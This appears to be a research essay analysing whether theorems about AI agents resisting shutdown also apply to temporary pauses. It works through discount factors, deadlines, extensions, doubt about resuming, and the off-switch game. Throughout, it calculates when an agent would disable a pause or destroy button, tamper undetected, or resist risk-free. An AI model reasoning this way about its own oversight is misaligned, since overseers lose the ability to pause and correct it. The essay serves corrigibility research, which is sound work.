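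A pause takes the same share of the fund's final sum whether the date is 100 steps away or 1,000. A longer horizon does reduce the relative loss for an agent that earns one point per step until a fixed date. If that agent pauses for 10 steps, it loses 10 percent of its total over 100 steps but only 1 percent over 1,000.

A longer horizon makes the absolute loss much larger. If the fund starts with $1, the pause costs it about 26 cents over 100 steps and almost $2,000 over 1,000 steps.

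This applies only if growth depends on the agent's activity. Money in a savings account keeps earning interest while its owner sleeps. Similarly, some agents' earlier work, such as a published tool or a planted forest, may keep growing in value during a pause.

### What agents do as time runs out

Having little time left may change how an agent pursues its goal, as well as its chance of success. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents with and without information about the time remaining. In one task, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, it can stay in line, with a 50 percent chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80 percent chance of moving up but a 10 percent chance of a collision that ends the run. It is rewarded only for reaching the exit. Agents that observed the time left learned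 to adjust how often they overtook, while the others learned a fixed mixture of staying and overtaking for each place in the queue.

A short pause can make this car drive more dangerously. When it is one place from the exit with two steps left, its best plan is to queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which gives it a 90 percent chance of getting out and a 5 percent chance of a collision. If a pause takes away one of the two steps, its best choice is to overtake at once. Its chance of getting out then falls to 80 percent, and the chance of a collision doubles to 10 percent (own calculation). Queueing would have given it only a 50 percent chance of getting out, so by overtaking the car recovers some of what it would have lost to the pause, but it puts other drivers at greater risk.

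Too little time can also make an agent give up. In another task, Pardo and colleagues gave agents three steps to reach a goal on a grid and deducted a point for each move. An agent that observed the time left stayed where it was if the goal was too far away. An agent without a clock set off anyway and lost points on moves that could not succeed. It also wouldn't adjust its behaviour after a pause, even if the pause had left too little time to reach the goal.

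An economic model in *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) predicts a similar turn to risky methods. An entrepreneur who does not discount future payoffs has to solve a problem by a deadline. The entrepreneur can try an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed, or look for a better approach, which then takes more time to turn into a solution. Near the deadline, a better approach would come too late to be useful, so the entrepreneur goes back to the initial idea even though it may not work. Carnehl and Schneider call this a "Hail Mary", after the last-second pass in American football.

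The formula for the cost of a pause still works if agents adapt in this way, as long as F(t) is the agent's best achievable chance of success with t days left. If we assumed the agent kept its old method, we would overestimate its loss and miss the extra risks it takes.

A time limit in training doesn't always give an agent a reason to hurry. Developers often cut training runs short to expose an agent to more varied situations. If the training method treats the cutoff as the end of the task, the agent learns to ignore everything after it. Pardo and colleagues instead counted an estimate of the rewards the agent would have earned after the cutoff. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in runs of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Pausing such an agent doesn't use up limited time, because the cutoff in its training was not a deadline for the task.

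### Extending the deadline by the length of the pause

If a pause lasts L days and the overseers move the deadline back by L days, the agent has as much working time as before. Its chance of success is F(t−L+L) = F(t). This holds for any task, however tight the deadline or uncertain the work. The agent also has no new reason to take risks. The car in the queue can go back to its safer plan if it gets one extra step to replace the one it lost.

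An extension as long as the pause makes the loss small again for patient agents but doesn't remove it, because an agent that discounts still receives its reward later. At γ = 0.999 per day, an agent with 24 days left for its 20-day task loses 0.3 percent of its expected reward from a 3-day pause with a 3-day extension, and about 27 percent without the extension (own calculation).

The extension should be as long as the pause. If the overseers gave this agent five extra days for a 3-day pause, its chance of success would rise from 79 to 88 percent, and it would have a reason to provoke pauses. Extra time may also change how an agent works. Carnehl and Schneider found that a longer deadline may raise the chance of success by less than an investor would hope, because the entrepreneur spends some of the added time on a risky initial idea that could save effort. A matching extension doesn't have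 this effect, because the agent resumes with as much time as it had before the pause.

The agent also has to expect the extension when it decides how to respond to the pause. If it thinks the overseers are 90 percent likely to keep their promise, the pause lowers its expected chance of success by about 2 percentage points instead of 21. An extension that comes as a surprise may arrive too late. Another of Pardo and colleagues' hopping robots, which was told when its run would end, learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance. Extra time wouldn't help it once it had jumped, because it would already be falling.

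Overseers can only extend deadlines they control. They can give the report-writing agent another week, but they can't delay a rival's patent, and moving the 9:00 meeting for the coffee would inconvenience everyone attending. When an opportunity may close at random, they could try to keep it open during the pause, for instance by paying a customer to wait. Otherwise they would have to offer the agent a larger reward. If the opportunity has a 2 percent chance of closing each day, the reward would have to be about 22 percent larger to make up for a 10-day pause (own calculation).

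## Whether the theorems about shutdown apply to pauses

Extending a deadline can make up for a pause but not for a termination, because an agent that never resumes cannot use the extra time. The best-known theorems about why agents would resist shutdown all concern termination. To see whether they also apply to pauses, we can replace the shutdown in each theorem with a k-step pause and check which parts of the argument still hold.

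### A button that costs nothing to control

The first of three theorems by Thornley is about an agent in a "shutdown-influencing state", where it can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects nothing else, so trying to prevent a press uses up no time or resources.

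Thornley proves that an agent in this state will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers that nobody press the button, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers that somebody press it. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The other conditions require the agent's preferences to be consistent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

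The theorem applies to pauses because none of these conditions requires the shutdown to be permanent. If the button pauses the agent for ten steps, the agent compares its prospects with and without the pause, and it chooses to prevent the pause if it likes pausing even slightly less.

But the theorem concerns only the direction of the agent's preference, and the strength of that preference differs greatly between a termination and a pause. An agent with an ongoing goal and γ = 0.999 loses 1,000 points in a termination and about 10 in a ten-step pause. Prevention lowers the chance of a press by 40 percentage points, so it saves an expected 400 points when the press would cause a termination and 4 when it would cause a pause (own calculation). The agent chooses prevention in both cases if it loses no points by doing so, but only in the termination case if it loses five.

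An agent that doesn't discount the future and can still finish on time after a pause has equally good prospects whether or not it is paused, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press of the pause button. If the overseers extend its deadline by more than the length of the pause, the agent may prefer to be paused. If it does, the theorem implies that it will try to get someone to press the button.

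### Why exact indifference is fragile

Designers might hope to avoid both problems by making the agent indifferent to the button, but the second theorem suggests that such indifference will be rare. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If such an agent is indifferent between two prospects, any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent prefer it.

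Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

The same count holds if we compare runs that contain a pause with runs that don't. But if the agent cares only about how many facts it finds by a deadline, it is indifferent in the six pairs where both runs yield the same number. A pause that fits within the agent's slack always produces one of those pairs, while a termination does so only if the agent had nothing left to find. Indifference to a pause is therefore an ordinary result of slack, but the agent will want to avoid any pause that makes it lose even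 one fact.

### How much a patient agent would pay

The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent can prevent shutdown without giving anything up. It covers agents that are at least a little patient, meaning they will sometimes accept less now to get more later. Suppose somebody will shut the fact-finding agent down for good at step 2 unless it spends step 1 preventing this. It can find 50 facts at step 1 and then be shut down, or find none at step 1 and 101 at step 2. If it is patient enough to prefer the 101 facts, it will give up the 50 to prevent the shutdown.

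A more patient agent would give up more. If 1.1 later facts were enough to make up for each fact now, it would give up as many as 91 facts at step 1 to get the 101 at step 2 (own calculation).

Suppose the shutdown is instead a one-step pause, and the 101 facts are still there afterwards. If the agent accepts the pause, it finds 50 facts at step 1, none at step 2 and 101 at step 3. If it prevents the pause, it finds 101 facts at step 2 and has nothing left to find. Accepting the pause gives it 151 facts instead of 101, although it finds the 101 one step later.

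The table shows the most that the agent would give up in each case, measured in facts found at step 1 (own calculation).

| Discount factor γ | To prevent a shutdown | To prevent a one-step pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 100.9 | 0.1 |

As this agent becomes more patient, it would give up more facts to prevent a shutdown and fewer to prevent a pause. It would not give up 50 facts to avoid the pause at any value of γ, because a one-step delay reduces the present value of 101 facts by at most about 25.

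If the agent can instead find 101 facts at every step and never runs out, it cannot make up for the missed step, so a patient agent would again give up 50 facts to prevent the pause. It would never give up more than 101, however patient it was.

The proof of the third theorem still works formally if we replace the shutdown with a pause, but it then compares an agent that accepts a loss and gets the later gain with an agent that pauses and does not get it. That comparison is right for a shutdown, because an agent that has stopped for good gets no later gains, but wrong for a pause whenever the gain is still available afterwards.

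One proposed remedy is to train impatient agents and accept that they will be less useful. Thornley considers this promising, and sees the key question as whether manipulating the button will always require an agent to give up more than it is willing to. If the button terminates the agent, the loss needed to deter manipulation grows as agents become more patient. But for a single ten-step pause of an agent that earns one point per step, any loss above ten points is enough.

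### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad objects that in the first theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drop it when its owner says so. Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a human can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

Such a request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues. It also means that tampering with the button would go against somebody's stated wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes is no longer indifferent to tampering, so it does not meet one of the theorem's conditions.

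The best reply is that developers can't yet be confident that an agent cares enough. Thornley argues that an agent trained not to block its button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. An aversion to blocking the button that was strong enough in training might also give way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, which needs its own argument. That seems a fair criticism of the theorem's scope, but it offers no reassurance about an agent that has a single goal and gives human wishes no weight.

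Even that agent may have a reason to comply with a request to pause. Suppose it has an ongoing goal with γ = 0.999, and the worst that can happen is that it earns nothing more. Someone warns that its equipment may break beyond repair if it continues. This gives it no reason to accept termination, because a terminated agent earns nothing more either. But a ten-step pause would take away only about 1 percent of its total, so a pause that removed the danger would be worth accepting if the agent thought the chance of a breakdown was higher than that. The objection about evidence is therefore stronger for pauses than for the shutdowns it was meant for.

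A weak aversion to tampering also has more effect when the agent has less to lose. If the agent disliked tampering as much as losing 20 points, the aversion would outweigh the 10 points lost in a pause but not the 1,000 lost in a termination. The aversion would still have gaps, but the agent would have little reason to spend much effort looking for one to avoid a pause.

### Why some results need a state with no way out

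Other theorems concern how many possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and several co-authors compare the futures an agent can reach. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, while an active agent can choose among many. Under most ways of assigning rewards, the best state is one the agent can reach only by staying active.

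Suppose an active agent can choose among nine states and stay in any of them forever. Each of these states, and the shutdown state, gives a reward per step drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has the highest reward in 10% of cases, so a very patient agent would avoid it in the other 90%. The best of the nine other states gives an average reward of 0.9 per step, compared with 0.5 for the shutdown state (own calculation).

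Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended this reasoning to trained agents in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behavior in the situations the agent met in training. The agent then faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to unfamiliar states. If a reward function favors shutting down, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that doesn't, provided γ is high enough. Since both functions are equally likely, and there may be many states to swap with, most of the functions the agent might have learned would favor avoiding shutdown.

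Both arguments require a shutdown state that the agent cannot leave. An agent that shuts down gets that state's reward at every later step, so a sufficiently patient agent will prefer any better state, even one that is only slightly better and hard to reach. An agent that pauses gets the paused state's reward for only k steps and can then go to any of the nine other states. In the example, with γ = 0.999, a ten-step pause lowers the agent's average reward across the possible goals from 0.9 to about 0.896 points per step, while shutdown lowers it to 0.5.

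In nine cases out of ten, the agent would still prefer to spend those ten steps in its favorite state. So under most goals, it does better to avoid the pause if it loses nothing by doing so, just as with shutdown. But the agent can never gain more than ten points by avoiding the pause, so it would do better to accept it than to take a detour that would lose it more than that.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has never before had the chance to steal an unattended albino snake can still be expected not to, because they have learned more general lessons about theft. Today's trained models generalize similarly. The assumption also oddly implies that listing another wrong option always makes the agent less likely to do the right thing.

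This objection is a serious problem for the theorem. Current training may still include too few shutdown requests for agents to learn how to respond to them. Thorstad accepts this narrower concern but notes that the theorem does not establish it. The objection is about which goals agents are likely to learn, so it applies to shutdowns and pauses alike. But the limit on how much a pause can set back an agent holds whichever of these goals the agent has learned.

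### A robot with a pause button and a destroy button

Few formal models include both shutdowns and pauses. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyze a robot whose only aim is to give people power, meaning the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They measure power in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit of power, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes.

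In their model, a single person has more power while the robot is active and helping than while it is paused or destroyed. The robot decides whether to enable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button gives the person one extra bit of power, because they can then decide whether to press it. But the robot also expects the person to use the buttons. At each step there is a chance p that the person wants it paused, and a chance q that they destroy it if they can.

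Heitzig and Potham prove that for most combinations of these numbers, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled. The exceptions arise when interruptions are too likely or the person depends too heavily on the robot's help. In a simulation, the person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ was 0.99. The robot enabled only the pause button when p was below about 1/11 and the chance of destruction was not negligible. If the person was almost certain to pause it, the robot disabled both buttons.

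A simple calculation gives roughly this threshold. The pause button adds one bit at every step and removes ten bits at each step when the robot is paused, so the two effects balance when p, the fraction of steps spent paused, is about one in ten. The threshold is slightly lower than this because the robot gives extra weight to steps at which the person has little power.

Destruction takes away those ten bits at every later step. If p is 0.05, Heitzig and Potham's approximate condition implies that the robot would also enable the destroy button only if q were below about one in a thousand (own calculation). That threshold is roughly a hundred times stricter than the one for pausing, which matches the robot's effective horizon of a hundred steps.

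The figure of 1/11 is less certain than the difference between the buttons because it depends on the weighting formula. In the proof, a step's weight depends on the number of bits raised to a negative power. In the paper's general formula, the weight shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, so low-power steps count for much more. Under that formula, with the product of its two inequality-aversion parameters set to 1, the robot would enable the pause button only if p were below about one in a thousand (own calculation).

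The robot's goal also differs from an ordinary task because it includes giving the person the choice to pause, which is why the robot leaves the pause button enabled. A coffee robot gains nothing from a working pause button. If it could disable the button without any drawback, it would do so whenever it expected pauses to delay the coffee in a way that mattered. The comparison between losing something for a few steps and losing it for good still applies to ordinary goals.

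### Agents that do not care how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to avoid the second and third theorems by training agents whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent has preferences only between runs with the same number of steps before shutdown. For example, it prefers five paperclips to four if both runs last equally long. But it has no preference between five paperclips in a short run and a hundred in a long one, and would choose between them at random.

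Outside training, an agent can rarely be certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options could leave it running for any of several lengths of time. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind would compare its options separately for each length and would never give up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

In one example, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip now and has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 percent chance of making the later two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. The agent still allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether the run is short (none instead of one) or long (two instead of three).

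The same rule can make the agent resist a pause. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that agents will still try to avoid other kinds of incapacitation. A trash-collecting robot, for instance, waits for a gap in the traffic because a collision could leave it idle until the signal comes. Like a collision, a pause that does not count as shutdown adds idle steps without changing the length of the run.

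Suppose the agent makes one paperclip per step and will be shut down after five steps in any case. A two-step pause would leave it with three paperclips. If it can prevent the pause by giving up one paperclip, it will end up with four, so it prevents the pause (own calculation), even though it would let its overseers shut it down for good.

Extending the run does not solve this problem. Suppose the overseers promise to postpone the shutdown by two steps if the agent accepts the pause, so that it will probably still make five paperclips. The agent ignores that accepting makes a longer run more likely. It compares its options separately for five-step and seven-step runs, and in both cases it loses two paperclips by pausing and only one by preventing the pause. It therefore still prevents the pause, as long as both lengths are possible whatever it does.

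Designers could instead define a run's length as the number of steps before shutdown, excluding any steps between a pause signal and a resume signal. For any given length, the agent would then lose no paperclips by pausing and one by preventing the pause, so it would accept the pause. Designers should exclude only pauses that begin with the signal, because otherwise the trash-collecting robot would have no reason to look out for cars. An agent with enough slack would accept the pause under either definition, since it would still make all the paperclips it needed.

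Thorstad criticizes length-indifferent agents for giving up too much. In a test world where an agent can press a button to extend its run and collect more coins, such an agent chooses at random between the short and the long run, no matter how many coins the long run offers. In reply to a similar worry, Thornley argues that these agents can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now to earn $3 later, because these don't require changing the length of the run. Leaving paused steps out of the count would have a similar drawback, because the agent would not give up even one paperclip to warn overseers who were about to pause it for a thousand steps by mistake.

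## When a patient agent would accept a pause and when it would resist

An agent that cares how long it runs has to weigh what it would lose during a pause against the risk of resisting. Resistance can fail, and overseers who catch an agent tampering with its pause button may shut it down for good.

### The comply-or-resist rule

Suppose overseers announce a k-step pause to an agent with an ongoing goal, and V is the value of the agent's future without interruption. If the agent complies, it resumes with probability 1−ε and has the same future ahead of it, but k steps later. With a per-step discount factor of γ, complying is therefore worth (1−ε)·γ^k·V.

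Resisting directly reduces the agent's payoff by an amount c, such as the points it loses by taking a detour to disable the button. Resisting also leads to termination with probability q. If it otherwise prevents the pause completely, it is worth (1−q)·V − c.

The agent does better by resisting only if q is less than 1 − (1−ε)·γ^k − c/V. This threshold is the largest chance of termination worth risking to avoid the pause. The agent decides using its own estimates of ε and q, which may be wrong.

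The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a broader version of this comparison in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* An AI compares its best "rogue" option with its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee thinking of hacking her company's payment system. Her choice depends on how much she could steal, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if she fails, and how content she would be just to keep her job. Any scruples about stealing would count as part of c. For a patient agent, complying with a genuine pause is like keeping a good job, because it can still expect almost everything it would have had without the pause.

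### Why patience makes resistance a bad gamble

If the agent is certain to resume (ε = 0) and resisting carries no direct penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 1−γ^k, the share of V that the pause takes away. An agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore risk up to a 65 percent chance of termination to avoid a ten-step pause, but an agent with γ = 0.9999 would risk only up to 0.1 percent.

The best reason to expect patient agents to accept pauses is that by resisting, they would risk their whole future to save a few steps. The horizon argument starts from the fact that a patient agent would lose a great deal if it were terminated. When overseers want only a pause, that fact is a reason not to resist, because resisting could lead to termination.

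The threshold falls further if the agent loses points through the act of resisting. At γ = 0.999, where V is 1,000 points, a loss of five points halves the threshold to about 0.5 percent. If the agent loses ten points by resisting, it does better to comply even if resistance is sure to succeed.

Resistance may also fail without leading to termination, since the overseers might stop the agent from reaching the button and carry out the pause as planned. At γ = 0.999, resisting is then worthwhile only if the agent is about 100 times as likely to prevent the pause as to be terminated. An agent with a 50 percent chance of preventing the pause would resist only if its chance of termination was below about 0.5 percent. At γ = 0.9, resisting can be worthwhile even if termination is almost twice as likely as success (own calculation).

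A tight deadline can make even a patient agent resist a pause. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing on time, we replace γ^k in the rule with the fraction of its chance of success that remains after the pause. The agent with 24 days left for its 20-day task loses 27 percent of its chance of success to a 3-day pause. However patient it is, it would accept up to a 27 percent chance of termination to avoid the pause. With 40 days left, it would accept only about a 0.03 percent chance.

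### What a small doubt about resuming does

An agent can rarely be certain that a pause will end. The table compares an agent certain to resume after a ten-step pause with one that sees a 1 percent chance of never resuming (own calculation). The risk columns assume that resisting loses no points directly, and the points columns assume that resisting cannot lead to termination.

| Discount factor γ | Largest q worth risking, ε = 0 | Largest q worth risking, ε = 1% | Most points worth giving up, ε = 0 | Most points worth giving up, ε = 1% |
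|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65.1% | 65.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.0 | 109.9 |

The doubt barely affects the least patient agent, but it makes the most patient one willing to run eleven times as much risk as it would without the doubt. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches ε. A very patient agent therefore mostly compares the chance of termination if it complies with the chance if it resists, and the delay hardly matters.

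A doubt of ε reduces the agent's expected value more than a delay of k steps does once ε is larger than about k/H, where H is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9999, a 1 percent doubt reduces expected value by as much as an extra delay of about 100 steps.

Doubt about resuming also removes the fixed limit on what an agent would give up to avoid a pause. An agent that is certain to resume would give up at most ten points to avoid a ten-step pause. With a 1 percent doubt, it would give up almost 110 points at γ = 0.9999, and more if it were more patient, because it stands to lose at least 1 percent of V. The horizon argument therefore applies to uncertain pauses, but with the stakes multiplied by ε.

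Overseers who want a very patient agent to comply should worry less about the length of the pause than about whether the agent expects to resume. At γ = 0.9999, cutting the pause from ten steps to one lowers the threshold only from 1.1 to 1.01 percent. Keeping the ten-step pause but cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 percent lowers it to 0.2 percent (own calculation). Promises to preserve a paused model can lower ε if the agent believes them.

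### How a pause becomes permanent

Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 shows how a pause with a fixed end date can become permanent. Three days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, the German government decided to review the safety of its own nuclear plants. The review was to take three months, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE). The seven oldest plants stopped producing power for that period, and an eighth was already off the grid. None of the eight received permission to restart.

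The technical review did not make this outcome obvious. The German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* reports that in mid-May, the government's reactor safety experts found that German plants seemed better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and power failures. Two weeks later, an ethics commission concluded that the risks of nuclear power might not have changed but that people now saw them differently. It recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament passed a law to that effect on June 30, and the eight plants' operating licenses expired on August 6.

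An operator who judged the chance of restarting only by the likely results of the safety review would have been too optimistic. Other warning signs included a 2002 law that set out a gradual end to nuclear power and the government's decision to extend the plants' lifetimes only three months before the moratorium. An agent estimating ε would likewise have to consider everything that might influence its overseers, including matters unrelated to its own conduct.

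One case doesn't show how often this happens, and some moratoriums end. In 1974, scientists voluntarily halted some genetic-engineering experiments and later resumed them under safety rules.

A patient agent can tolerate extensions as long as the pause eventually ends. Suppose that whenever a ten-step pause is due to end, the overseers have an even chance of extending it by ten more steps. The pause then lasts 20 steps on average, and an agent with γ = 0.999 loses about 2 percent of V instead of 1 percent (own calculation).

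Each time overseers extend a pause, they give the agent more evidence that it will never end. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that its overseers don't intend to restart it. Overseers who do intend to restart it would extend the pause half the time, while those who don't would always extend it. After five extensions, the agent should put the chance of never resuming at about 24 percent (own calculation). If it can still resist at that point, it has far more reason to do so than it had at the start.

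Extending a pause is more serious for an agent with a deadline. If a ten-day pause uses up all its slack, any extension will make it miss the deadline, so a 50% chance of an extension gives it a 50% chance of losing the whole reward.

Developers may also build a better agent during the pause and never restart the old one. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent per step, it is about 1 percent over a ten-step pause and almost 10 percent over a 100-step pause. This risk matters only if the successor would serve the old agent's goal less well and the pause makes replacement more likely. If the developers would have replaced a working agent just as readily, its value V already reflects the risk.

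### Why a new goal counts as termination

Overseers may pause an agent to change its goal. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives several reasons they might want to: they may have specified the goal badly, the agent may have learned it badly, or they may now want something different. Hudson remarks that we can think of a goal update as a shutdown in which a different agent takes over.

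If programmers change an agent's goal during a pause, as they did when they switched the stamp-collecting agent to bottle caps, nobody pursues the old goal afterwards. Judged by the old goal, the pause was a termination, so the agent should include the chance of such a change in ε.

Many goal changes are partial. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the overseers will adjust the goal, and that the adjusted agent would still achieve 80 percent of the old goal. The expected loss is then the same as from a 1 percent chance of termination.

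All of this assumes that the agent judges its future by the goal it has now. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, challenges the claim that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means required by a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when the failure would occur. In an example from the online debate about the paper, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On this view, turning it down isn't a failure, because she no longer had the goal.

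A critic in the same debate replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue, and pressing the button is a necessary means to that end. The critic concludes that she is irrational when she makes that decision.

The reply seems right for the agents considered here, which add up their expected future rewards according to their present goal. Designers could instead build an agent that judges each future step by whatever goal it will have then. Such an agent would not count a change of goal as a loss, so it would have less reason to resist a pause. But as another participant in the debate points out, it would try to switch immediately to a very easy goal, making it useless for its original task.

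Developers may change a model's goal by retraining it repeatedly, without any interruption that the model could observe. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likens this to replacement and leaves open whether the usual reasoning about resistance applies to such a system. An agent that expected such retraining might gain little by resisting an announced pause, because its goal could change anyway.

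### When resisting is free and safe

Patience makes the loss from a pause small, but rarely zero. Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent that could cancel a pause without losing or risking anything, perhaps by changing a setting nobody checks, would do so to save even a thousandth of V.

An agent that is sure it will resume and has plenty of slack before its deadline loses nothing by pausing. But if it has any doubt about resuming, then even with a generous deadline it has a reason to prevent the pause when it can do so without setting back its goal.

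The case for expecting patient agents to accept pauses depends on resistance being risky, so it fails for an agent that can resist safely, as a very capable agent might often be able to do. Carlsmith says that much of the classic literature on AI risk describes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI wouldn't have to worry about failing, so even a slight preference for taking over would make it the best option. If the AI had scruples about one method, it could probably find another. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have this advantage if AI progress were very fast, but thinks this is far from certain, partly because slightly weaker AIs could help to restrain it.

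Hudson finds a similar gap in a method for making agents accept new goals. The method lets an agent refuse an update without penalty. If the agent accepts, it gets the reward it would have received for refusing, plus a small bonus. The agent therefore has no reason to give up anything to prevent an update, but it also has no strict reason to avoid preventing one when it would lose nothing by doing so. Hudson therefore advises developers to make sure that interfering with updates always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

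A slight penalty for resisting would not deter an agent that still pursues its original goal in the ordinary way. If the agent saw a 1 percent chance that it would not resume, and resistance carried no risk, the penalty would have to exceed 1 percent of V. For a very patient agent, overseers may find it easier to raise the chance of detection than to impose a penalty that large.

### Pauses that correct mistakes

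So far, the agent has had nothing to gain from the pause itself. This is true of what Clark calls a "settled" agent, which doesn't expect human intervention to teach it anything useful or correct its errors.

Other agents may benefit from a pause. An agent may be unsure what its overseers want and treat their decision to intervene as evidence about it. Clark notes that an agent can also value oversight when it is certain of its goal but expects to make mistakes in pursuing it.

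Suppose the overseers use a ten-step pause to fix a problem, and the fix raises all the agent's later rewards by the same percentage. The agent sees a 1 percent chance that it will never resume, and it could resist the pause without losing any reward or taking any risk. At γ = 0.9999, it would accept the pause if it expected the fix to raise its later rewards by more than 1.1 percent. At γ = 0.999, the increase would have to be about 2 percent, and at γ = 0.9, the rewards would have to almost triple (own calculation).

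The best-known model of an agent that values correction is the off-switch game. A robot aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, the robot never does worse on average by letting them decide. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person, letting them decide is strictly best, because they will stop the action only if it would do harm, which the robot also wants to avoid.

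In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the model with an example from Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves a booking worth 30 on average. Otherwise she declines and gets zero, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would benefit, with a range from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth slightly more, 40.5.

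Asking takes no time in this model, but suppose Rob has to wait ten steps for Alice's answer. With the more confident estimate and γ = 0.99, the value of asking falls to 36.6, so Rob does better to book at once. At γ = 0.999, it falls only to 40.1, so he does better to wait (own calculation). An agent that might be corrected therefore finds a pause more attractive when it is more patient, since even a small chance of avoiding a mistake can be worth a short delay.

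But the result depends on the person's decision being reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They also prove that if a robot is certain of the person's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

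Neth points out that the robot might also misunderstand a rational person, for instance because of a noisy connection. Suppose Rob mishears some of Alice's answers, taking yes for no and no for yes. With the less confident estimate, from −40 to 60, asking is worthwhile as long as Rob mishears less than about 31 percent of her answers. With the more confident estimate, the limit is only about 1.2 percent (own calculation). An agent that is already confident therefore gains from deferring to its overseers only if they are very reliable.

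Neth also doubts that agents will always value learning. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. Perfect updating also takes a lot of computation, so a realistic agent should allow for the chance that it will update incorrectly. In some situations, that chance makes it better to reject free information.

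*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't. It proves that the AI may then have a reason to disable its off-switch even if the person is perfectly rational, because a rational person who lacks an important fact can still make a bad decision.

A pause could reduce this problem by giving overseers time to find out what the agent knows before they decide whether to end its work. An agent that expected them to do this would have less reason to resist a pause than an immediate shutdown. A settled agent would still see no benefit, so the original comply-or-resist rule still applies to it.

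### What overseers can learn from an accepted pause

The comply-or-resist rule does not depend on what an agent is trying to achieve. Termination would prevent a patient agent with a harmful goal from achieving it, while a short pause would only delay the agent. It therefore has the same reason to accept the pause as an agent with a good goal.

Suppose half of all agents have good goals. Those agents accept a pause 99 percent of the time, and agents with bad goals accept it 95 percent of the time because resisting is risky. An overseer who sees an agent accept should then raise their estimate of the chance that it has good goals only from 50 to 51 percent. If resisting seemed to have no risk or other downside, and only 20 percent of the agents with bad goals accepted, the same observation would raise the estimate to 83 percent (own calculation).

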